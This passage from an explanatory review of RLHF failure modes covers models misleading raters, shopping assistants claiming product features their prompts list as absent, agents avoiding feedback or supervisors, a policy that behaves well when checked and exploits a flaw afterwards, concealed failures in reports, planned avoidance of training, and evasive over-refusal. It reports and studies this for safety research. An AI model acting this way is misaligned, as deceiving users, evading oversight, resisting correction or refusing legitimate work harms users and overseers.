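Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the three experiments, the one with questions and the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near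 50%, the level of guessing.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages accounted for most of the improvement. But even with the faults restored, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the faults. The original fall was also small, because the model started at about 52% on two-option questions and had little accuracy to lose.

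In a longer version of the post, the original authors reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They say many companies without the largest labs' computing power also shorten their inputs. They also say they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they still consider the deception unintended.

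This is a reasonable defence of the word "unintended", but a weaker one of the claim to have used a standard RLHF pipeline. The paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without a passage, but the main text doesn't mention this. Wen and colleagues' raters did have the passage. The reply also gives no reason, other than the computing required, for withholding most of the passage from the policy, even though the policy had to answer the question.

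### What remains of the result

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products that learned from users' feedback, and they consider it a plausible risk for future models. But they question how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

The raters' mistakes still count as evidence, because nobody has shown a fault in how Wen and colleagues measured them. People who had the passage accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the originals. This supports the claim that optimising a policy against a reward that can't detect errors can make those errors harder for people to detect, but not the broader claim that RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well raters would judge the corrected model.

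The shortened text weakens the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of that result. But the reward in that experiment came from two easy tests, not human ratings, so the result shows the danger of incomplete checks more directly than the danger of human feedback.

### Assistants that promise what the customer wants

The experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the missing passage because its shopping assistants, based on Llama 2 and Llama 3, had the relevant information in their prompts. The paper takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard for whether they are true.

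A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant can see a table of features. Liang and colleagues created 3,600 scenarios in which the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the feature unspecified. They then counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had it. These are the results for Llama 3:

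| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed it before RLHF | Assistant claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Over the same training, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

To test whether the model had become confused about the products, they compared its claims with its answers to direct multiple-choice questions. Their "Bullshit Index" is

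$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\,\text{corr}(p, y)\,|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked directly, and $y$ is 1 if it tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is near 0 for a model whose claims follow its own estimates. It is also near 0 for a consistent liar, whose claims are reliably the opposite of its estimates. It is near 1 for a model that makes the same claims regardless. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth, not lost track of it. Multiple-choice probabilities are an imperfect measure of what a model "believes", but the results in the table point the same way, because the assistant often claimed a feature that its own prompt listed as absent.

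True but misleading statements, known as paltering, also became more harmful after RLHF. The researchers scored each purchase from 1, for the cheapest suitable product, to −1, for an unsuitable one, with 0 for buying nothing. After adjusting for other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with scores 0.49 points lower before RLHF and 0.89 points lower after it.

This training used no human ratings. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLHS*, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a rater can't check a claim and rewards good news, but it doesn't measure how often real customers would be fooled. The effect was also much weaker on a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant, where four forms of misleading language increased by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58%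 in the shopping scenarios.

### Rating the outcome

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the rater has seen a predicted outcome. After the conversation, a simulated customer chooses a product, and a language model predicts what happens next. For example, a customer who buys a television will eventually learn whether it has 8K resolution.

In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate the customer's benefit $U$ in different ways:

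$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{customer's belief}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{world model}}[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of affairs, such as the television's resolution. The assistant can raise the immediate rating by making the customer believe $s$ is better than it is. It can't raise the hindsight rating this way, because the model that predicts the outcome doesn't take the conversation as input.

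Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight ratings. With immediate ratings, however, the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, it ended above zero. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the options had it. Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight training led to higher benefit and satisfaction in an online study with people.

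The method depends on how well the outcome can be predicted. In the shop example, a table of features is enough to predict it. In the leftover rice example, the predicting model has to account for the toxin surviving reheating. If it doesn't, it will predict that the meal goes well, and the rater will reward the dangerous advice. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort such errors, since its words can't influence them. But training can still reward advice that looks good because of the errors.

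### More time, more raters and more expertise

Raters can also judge better before the outcome is known. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for passages that most people would need about fifteen minutes to read, so more time would probably have helped, but it may not be enough on its own. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the share of wrong answers accepted still rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training. A reward model that was not shown the passage could not repeat whatever checking those people had done. The programming raters spent more time on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes, because their extra tests were simple ones of the kind the model had learned to pass.

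Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured the effect of combining several raters' verdicts. Their 475 participants used online research to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and their verdicts were compared with earlier ones from higher-quality raters. Individual participants matched the earlier verdicts 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched them 80.6% of the time, but voting can't correct a misconception that most raters share.

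The gap between the participants and the higher-quality raters suggests that expertise matters, although the experiment doesn't separate skill from time or instructions. However, Wen and colleagues chose raters who were experienced in reading or programming and tested them in advance, and the trained models still misled them. Experts may also disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about what counts as a good answer.

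### Help from other models

A language model can help raters check claims. Jain and colleagues built a model that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority.

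People still did better than the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. The human majority was right on 71.3% of them and the model on 60.5%. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because these were only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly exaggerated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

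They then gave raters different kinds of help with the hard sentences. Search results and quotations alone raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%. When raters also saw the model's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. For the rice question, providing only evidence would mean showing the rater a food safety page about the toxin without a verdict on the answer, so the rater could check the page but would still have to decide.

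As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps experienced raters.

Written critiques carry a similar risk. In 2024, OpenAI built an early critique model, CriticGPT, to find errors in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A rater adds nothing by always accepting the critique, and makes the result worse by sometimes rejecting a correct one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive explanation. For the rice question, a critique that names the toxin would help most raters, but a fluent critique that wrongly calls the warning excessive could mislead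 them.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that one side will expose false claims the judge would have missed. Jain and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with debate helping only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a passage. In a 2022 experiment they cite, two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, possibly because hearing a case for both sides can make a correct answer seem doubtful. They also cite earlier studies in which contrasting explanations made people less likely to trust a model when it was wrong, but also when it was right.

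### Written criteria and automatic checks

Rubrics help if raters or models can judge separate criteria more reliably than the whole answer. *Machine Bullshit* offers a test. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for four kinds of misleading language, such as vague qualifiers and claims without evidence, and had OpenAI's o3-mini apply them. The model's verdicts matched the human participants' majority view 70 to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of the participants agreed.

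But the participants rarely agreed that strongly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.03 to 0.18. Matching the majority is less impressive when the majority is narrow. A precisely defined criterion can also be hard to apply. To recognise paltering, for example, a rater has to know which facts the assistant left out.

Software can check some criteria without human judgement. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time rewarding a program only if it passed all of its tests and an answer only if it was correct. Correctness rose, and raters accepted only slightly more wrong answers than before training, far fewer than after training on the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flaws in the reward caused much of the damage, though it comes from a smaller sample of 160 problems per task.

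The same experiments show that automatic checks can fail by covering too little or by leaving the explanation unchecked. Rewarding programs for passing their two easiest tests barely raised correctness and produced programs that also passed the raters' own simple tests. Passing more tests is better evidence, but a developer has to write them, and tests for one kind of error provide little evidence about others. Checking only the final answer also doesn't improve the explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the correct choice on the reading questions, the arguments remained unconvincing and raters often answered that they were unsure, and a user who can't tell that an answer is correct may not benefit from it.

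Developers can have a program check the parts of an answer it can verify and leave the rest to people. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in earlier debate experiments had a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in the passage. Such a tool would catch the evidence that Wen and colleagues' model invented, but not the real quotations it took out of context, so a rater would still have to read the surrounding text.

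## When an agent gains by avoiding feedback

Better raters and checks can only improve judgements of work that somebody rates. An agent that works over many steps may influence which parts of its work are rated, and it sometimes gets more reward when a part goes unrated.

### A small example

Suppose an agent does a series of jobs. After each one, it can hand its work to a rater or move on without a rating. Good work gets +1, bad work gets −1, and unrated work counts as 0. If the work is good with probability $q$, a rating is worth on average

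$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\times(-1) = 2q - 1$$

Handing in the work earns 0.4 per job when $q = 0.7$ and $-0.2$ when $q = 0.4$, so in the second case the agent does better by moving on. The two options earn the same at $q = 0.5$.

An agent can learn to avoid feedback even if avoidance is never rewarded. Each −1 makes the agent less likely to hand in work and so more likely to move on, which is its only other option. If the agent starts out equally likely to do either, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has an 88% chance of moving on when $q = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

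The developer wanted the agent to earn more by raising $q$. But the agent needs ratings to learn what good work looks like, so if it rarely hands anything in, it may stay at $q = 0.4$ indefinitely.

Agents that are usually right can also gain from avoiding feedback if they can tell which jobs went badly. Suppose half the jobs are easy and half are hard, and the agent does 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones well. Averaged over all jobs, it earns 0.2 per job if it hands in everything and 0.4 if it hands in only the easy ones. In the second case, the rater sees a 90% success rate when the true rate is 60%.

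Adding 1 to every rating removes this incentive. Good work now gets 2 and bad work gets 0, so a rating is worth $2q$, which is never less than the 0 for unrated work. But when the agent also influences how many ratings it receives, the total over $N$ ratings becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i + 1) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i + N$$

and the extra $N$ pays the agent to collect more ratings. Suppose it can finish a job in one good step or drag it out over ten steps, each with only a 20% chance of being good. Under the original ratings, the single step earns 1 and the ten steps lose 6. With 1 added to each, the single step earns 2 and the ten poor steps earn 4.

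Adding a constant to every score matters here because the number of scores varies. It made no difference in the Bradley–Terry model, where every response got exactly one score.

### Praise loops and early exits

Experiments with human trainers have produced the same problem. The trainer watches an agent act and praises or criticises it as it goes, and the algorithm converts this feedback into numbers. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents that try to maximise the sum of these numbers. Their trainers taught a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 cells to a goal at least 19 steps away, pressing one key for +1 and another for −1.

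People tend to give more praise than criticism, a bias that Knox and Stone call reward positivity. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away from it, and the episode ends at the goal. One step from the end, the agent can finish and earn 1. It can also step back, return, and then finish. If it values each later reward at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the detour is better when

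$$-0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2 > 1$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ above about 0.82. After the detour, the agent faces the same choice again, so it keeps stepping back and forth and never finishes. If the trainer criticised wrong steps as strongly as they praised right ones, the detour would never pay.

Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit", a problem they had already described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In the maze, 86.6% of trainers created at least one. Performance was best when $\gamma$ was low and fell sharply as it approached 1. Among agents with a high $\gamma$, those that performed well had received the most criticism, which is consistent with the calculation. The algorithm recalculated the best route about 40 times per step, so the agents were probably avoiding the goal because doing so scored better on their objective, not because they had failed to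 learn.

Earlier researchers had mostly used low values of $\gamma$ for human feedback, often between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas values below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards. A low $\gamma$ prevents the loop by making the agent short-sighted, but the trainer then has to guide it step by step. Knox and Stone found that sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, without ending the task, worked well even with $\gamma = 0.99$, because reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. This method was less reliable when the agent couldn't recalculate its whole plan as thoroughly, and positive feedback again caused problems.

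Mostly negative feedback creates the opposite incentive, which is to end the episode early. If the average reward per step is −0.2 and the agent gives later rewards full weight, walking 19 steps to the goal totals −3.8. Falling into a pit three steps away, which also ends the episode, totals only −0.6, so the agent does better by falling in. Designers often use a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry, which works if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Knox and Stone also tested a maze with a failure state that ended the episode, but the problems there again came from excess praise. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that agents loop to collect praise, but the argument that agents exit early to escape penalties depends on the calculation above.

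These calculations treat the trainer's feedback as a fixed reward for each action, which it often isn't. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was scripted. Its first two attempts were bad, acceptable or good, depending on the group, and on the third it always took the acceptable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated the first step of that third attempt +9.8 on average if the dog's earlier attempts had been bad, −18.3 if acceptable and −10.8 if good.

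Because the trainers were judging improvement, an agent that adds up their feedback could earn more for mediocre work by doing badly first. MacGlashan and colleagues also cite earlier research, including a 2015 study by Ho and others, which found that agents that treat human feedback as a reward to maximise often loop through actions that earn praise.

They propose reading feedback as a comment on how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

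$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward it can expect from its usual behaviour there. Once the agent always takes the best action, the difference between them is zero, so a trainer who stops praising it isn't withdrawing anything. One of the researchers used their algorithm, COACH, to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. In COACH, an action that gets no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. The agent can still gain by avoiding feedback, because criticism makes the preceding actions less probable, including whatever brought the work to the trainer's attention.

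### Rewards that count when nobody reports them

The agent in the small example gains by avoiding ratings only because unrated work counts as 0. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) drops this assumption by using a framework called the monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new situation that depends only on the previous situation and the action. A Mon-MDP adds a monitor, such as a supervisor or a sensor, that determines whether the agent sees the reward.

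At each step $t$, the environment produces a reward $r^E_t$ for what the agent did. The monitor shows the agent either this number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "unobservable". The monitor can also produce its own reward, $r^M_t$, such as a cost for using it. The agent's task is to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\big(r^E_t + r^M_t\big)$$

including every $r^E_t$ that it never saw. In the small example, bad work would then count as −1 whether or not anyone rated it.

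| Scoring rule | Average value of a rated job | Average value of an unrated job | Gain from avoiding a rating when $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated work counts as 0 | $2q-1$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| The same, with 1 added to every rating | $2q$ | 0 | −0.8 |
| Unrated work keeps its true reward | $2q-1$ | $2q-1$ | 0 |

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees any reward, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still have given the same rewards. Scoring the missing rewards as zero would make bad work look better than it is and good work look worse. Leaving unrated work out of training avoids that distortion, but the agent may then learn only how to behave while somebody is watching.

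To maximise a reward it can't see, the agent has to learn from the times when the reward is visible. Parisi and colleagues list conditions under which earlier work proved that this succeeds. The agent must be able to keep reaching every situation, each reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must either show the true reward or show nothing. Human raters make mistakes, so the last condition is hard for them to meet.

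Even then, the agent has to explore in the right way. In one of their examples, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small reward at that end and a large one at the far right. It observes these rewards only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything unknown is excellent until experience shows otherwise. An agent using such an algorithm walks to the nearer reward without observing it, so its estimates stay high and it repeats the trip. It never presses the button, because the penalty is known and its estimates for both ends are already as high as they can be.

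Parisi and colleagues' solution is to make the agent regularly seek out whatever it has tried least, even when this looks unlikely to bring reward, but less often over time. They prove that under the listed conditions the agent eventually learns the best policy, and it outperformed existing methods in a set of small test environments.

The best policy in the corridor is to collect the large reward without pressing the button. An agent in a Mon-MDP can therefore also avoid feedback, but only to avoid the penalty for monitoring, since poor work reduces its total reward by the same amount whether or not it is monitored.

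Some rewards may never be visible, and Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm assumes the worst about these. In one illustration, an agent that can go left, up or right stops considering left after enough attempts fail to reveal the outcome. The researchers prove that the algorithm converges to the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. This caution may also lead the agent to give up something valuable that nobody could rate.

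In larger problems, the agent must generalise from the rewards it has seen to similar situations, and it can do this wrongly. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), Mohammedalamen calls this error overgeneralisation and presents a method that makes agents act cautiously where they can't observe rewards. If nobody ever sees any reward, the problem is "hopeless", since the agent has nothing to generalise from.

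The reward model in RLHF generalises in a similar way, but it removes the agent's gain from avoiding feedback only if it scores all of the agent's work and its predictions are good. The Mon-MDP framework specifies what an agent ought to maximise, but a developer still needs some estimate of the missing rewards to train a real agent to maximise it.

### Feedback that costs something

An agent may avoid feedback even when its unrated work counts in full, if asking for feedback uses up time, money or a rater's patience. Suppose it has two methods, one that earns 0.6 per job on average and one that loses 0.2, and doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random earns 0.2 on average. The agent can give up 0.5 to find out which method is better.

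With one job left, asking earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so guessing is better. With two jobs left and one guess for both, asking earns 0.7 and guessing earns 0.4. The agent should therefore ask for feedback early and stop once the answer would affect too little of its remaining work. Avoiding feedback can be sensible when the answer would add less reward than asking takes away. It becomes a problem when the agent looks only a step or two ahead, or when the rater would have learned something that the agent's calculation ignores, such as that the agent is unsafe.

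### Corrections that get in the way

A supervisor may also stop the agent or replace its action with another. If this prevents the agent from collecting a reward, the agent would gain by avoiding the supervisor. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether the agent learns to do so depends on the training algorithm.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each situation. After the agent receives reward $R$ and reaches situation $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

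$$R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a)$$

This assumes the agent will take the best available action next, even if a supervisor will prevent it. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of one particular next action, $a'$, in its target $R + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$. Langlois and Everitt call the algorithm Empirical Sarsa if $a'$ is the action carried out after any intervention, and Virtual Sarsa if $a'$ is the action the agent's own policy would have chosen.

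Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but a supervisor stops the agent in the corridor half the time, leaving it with nothing. A detour out of the supervisor's sight leads to a reward of 8. Ignoring discounting, agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa value the corridor at 10 and choose it, however often the supervisor intervenes. An agent trained with Empirical Sarsa values the corridor at 5 and takes the detour.

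Langlois and Everitt also tested evolution strategies, which try many variations of a whole policy and keep what earns the most reward. This method responds to anything that affects the total reward, including how a policy looks to a supervisor who inspects it before letting it act.

In the main experiment, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent could act in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy did in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3. In 10% of episodes, the environment reversed the agent's choice of simulation or reality. The averages below follow from these rules.

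| Training algorithm | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (Honest policy, for comparison) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the setting where nobody would intervene. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well when the supervisor checked it and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

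Ignoring interventions has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it. The switch and the whisky both changed the agent's actions, and each algorithm either took such changes into account in both tests or ignored them in both. A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which changes to present to the algorithm as interventions and which as ordinary consequences of an action.

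Langlois and Everitt also mention a 2018 experiment by Saunders and others, who trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions. The agent learned to produce inputs that the filter misclassified.

The proofs apply only to small problems in which the algorithm can store a separate value for every situation and action. The experiments did not include PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, so they don't show how a language model trained that way would respond to corrections. An algorithm that ignores interventions can still learn to avoid the rater. Q-learning would do so in the small example, because a missing rating there changes the reward itself.

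### Work the rater can't see

Raters can give feedback on time and still miss the fault, as with the robot hand's false grasp. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that raters form a belief about the rest and prefer whichever option they believe is better.

Let $G$ be the true value of everything the agent did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the rater expects after seeing part of it. Lang and colleagues define the rater's overestimate and underestimate as

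$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

Ordinary RLHF with unlimited data finds the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, while the best policy is the one with the highest average $G$. An RLHF policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the rater overestimates it more on average than the best policy and it also looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates it less on average than the best policy but its true value is also lower, so it gives up too much true value to make a good impression.

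For example, suppose an agent attempts a job that succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 4 and a failure that the rater sees is worth −4, which gives an average of 0.8. The agent could also work in a way that leaves the report blank when the job fails. An unreported failure is worth −5, because nobody knows to fix it, and the true average falls to 0.4. A rater who sees a blank report thinks there is a 50% chance that it conceals a failure and a 50% chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values the blank report at −2.5, and this way of working appears to be worth

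$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-2.5) = 1.4$$

RLHF would select the policy that conceals failures over the better policy, whose apparent and true values are both 0.8. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the concealing policy's value by 1.0 on average. RLHF would stop favoring that policy only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 80%.

Suspicious raters create the other problem. Suppose the agent can reliably do a different job, worth 4, and the report is normally blank after a success. The agent can instead write a long report that proves the job is done but wastes the rater's time, reducing the value to 3. Suppose also that the rater thinks a blank report is equally likely to mean success or that nothing happened. The blank report then looks worth only 2, so RLHF favours the long one, even though the blank one is actually worth more. Lang and colleagues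 compare this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting on past work to impress an adviser, leaving no time to discuss next steps.

They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that is best according to RLHF but not according to true value must show at least one of these problems. In simulations where an agent installed software and an artificial rater read its log, the agent switched between policies almost exactly where the theory predicted.

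The proof doesn't show how large the problem is in practice, since that depends on what raters can see and how well they guess the rest. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves would not be fooled on average. Real raters know much less, and Lang and colleagues point out that chatbot users already rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read.

### Reinforced and planned avoidance

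Avoidance can spread simply because it was followed by more reward than the alternative. The agent need not understand or dislike supervision for any of these results to occur. It must, however, sometimes avoid feedback during training, whether by chance or because it has copied the behaviour. Avoidance must also raise the reward that the algorithm records, and the algorithm must credit the increase to the avoidance. Under the optimal-policy formula, behaviour that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, but with $\beta = 0.1$ and a gain of 0.2, behaviour that starts at 1% rises to 7%.

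An agent could also avoid feedback because it predicts that the feedback would change it. Suppose it has a goal that it expects to achieve to a value of $V_{\text{keep}}$ if it stays as it is and $V_{\text{change}}$ if training alters it. If feedback leads to such a change with probability $p$, and avoidance costs $c$ now, the agent gains by its own standard when

$$p\,(V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{change}}) > c$$

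With values of 10 and 4 and a 50% chance of change, the agent would give up as much as 3 to prevent the feedback from taking effect. It might do this at the first opportunity, even if it had never been rewarded for avoiding feedback.

Planning of this kind requires much stronger assumptions. The agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, know that it is in training, predict roughly how feedback will alter its later behaviour, and be able to influence the feedback or its effect. Lang and colleagues, whose own theorem does not require such planning, cite a hypothetical case that Hubinger and others described in 2019 as deceptive alignment, in which an AI system convinces people that it shares their aims while it plans to take over later.

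An agent can look ahead without meeting these assumptions. Knox and Stone's agents planned many steps into the future and avoided the goal because they predicted that praise would stop there. They treated the predicted rewards as fixed and did not represent how new feedback might change their policy.

Behaviour alone can also be misleading. The policy that evolution strategies found behaved well during the supervisor's check and exploited the flaw afterwards, much as a scheming agent would. But it had no model of the supervisor and no expectations about training. The algorithm had tried many policies, and those that passed the check and then exploited the flaw received more reward.

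A better test is to change what an agent knows about future training while keeping its past rewards the same. If the agent avoids feedback because it plans around training, it should do so less after learning that the feedback won't be used to change it, whereas a learned habit should mostly persist. The test requires a system that can take in such information. Language models can do this, but the agents in these mazes and corridors could not.

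## Avoidance of feedback in language models

In ordinary chatbot training, a model has almost no way to avoid feedback, because the reward model scores every response, even an empty one or "I can't answer that." The agent in the small example could move on without a rating, but a chatbot trained this way can only change which score it gets.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an older proposal, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets feedback on only some of its experience. The agent's behaviour might then affect which experiences get rated.

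Even in ordinary training, a chatbot's policy has some indirect influence on the feedback it receives. Developers often collect new comparisons using responses from the latest version, and raters can judge only those responses. If the chatbot refuses every sensitive question in the same words, raters never see a more thoughtful refusal that they might have preferred.

### Where avoidance becomes possible

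Users, unlike paid raters, can choose not to give feedback. If a developer trains a chatbot only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, conversations without a click have no effect on training. The chatbot can therefore avoid criticism by making dissatisfied users less likely to click, even if it serves them just as badly. An agent that works over many steps may also decide whether to ask a question or request approval, which affects how much feedback it receives. A model with information about its training could also choose its behavior based on how it expects the feedback to change it.

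The table lists forms of avoidance that training could teach by rewarding them.

| Form of avoidance | What the model must be able to do | Status in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an evasive answer to escape a bad score | Write a response | Observed in chatbots trained on human ratings |
| Steering a user away from something that would lead to a bad rating | Talk with the person who rates it | Observed with simulated users |
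| Asking less because questions are costly or risky | Choose when to ask | Observed with simulated users |
| Skipping a request for approval because a "no" would cost reward | Choose when to request approval | Theoretical |
| Keeping bad work away from raters | Choose what to hand in | Theoretical |

### Evasive answers

An evasive answer is the mildest of these, because the model is still rated and avoids only a bad rating. A chatbot could answer the question about leftover rice with "Please consult a food safety professional." This answer can't make anyone ill, but the user learns nothing from it.

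The best-documented case is from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers did two kinds of task. In one, they asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

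Early on, many of the policies trained on this data gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. A model only has to recognise a harmful request to do this, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The scores fit this explanation. The policy's responses to provocative prompts scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its responses to requests for help scored in the ordinary range.

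Asking crowdworkers to choose the worse response made the problem harder to fix, because the model could learn from the data what to avoid but little about how to respond well once a conversation had turned hostile. The researchers wanted the model to act like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly corrected the imbalance by using more requests for help during reinforcement learning.

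Casper and colleagues list raters' preference for evasive text among simple human mistakes, and add that many raters may make the same one. Calling it a mistake seems unfair, because a flat refusal is often the correct choice when raters are asked only which response does less harm.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) states that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and that Anthropic's earlier assistant could get stuck evading for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. In Anthropic's next method, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, then learns from the revisions. A language model, rather than crowdworkers, then compares pairs of responses for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually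 never evasive" and usually explained its objections.

For the evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Under these instructions, the harmlessness scores of a model trained on the older human labels fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model had grown increasingly evasive, which its reward model still scored highly. This is good evidence that the raters' instructions largely determine whether evasion is rewarded. It also complicates the comparison between the two methods, because new instructions might have reduced evasion even with human labels. Too much training with the new method made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

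### Over-refusal in current models

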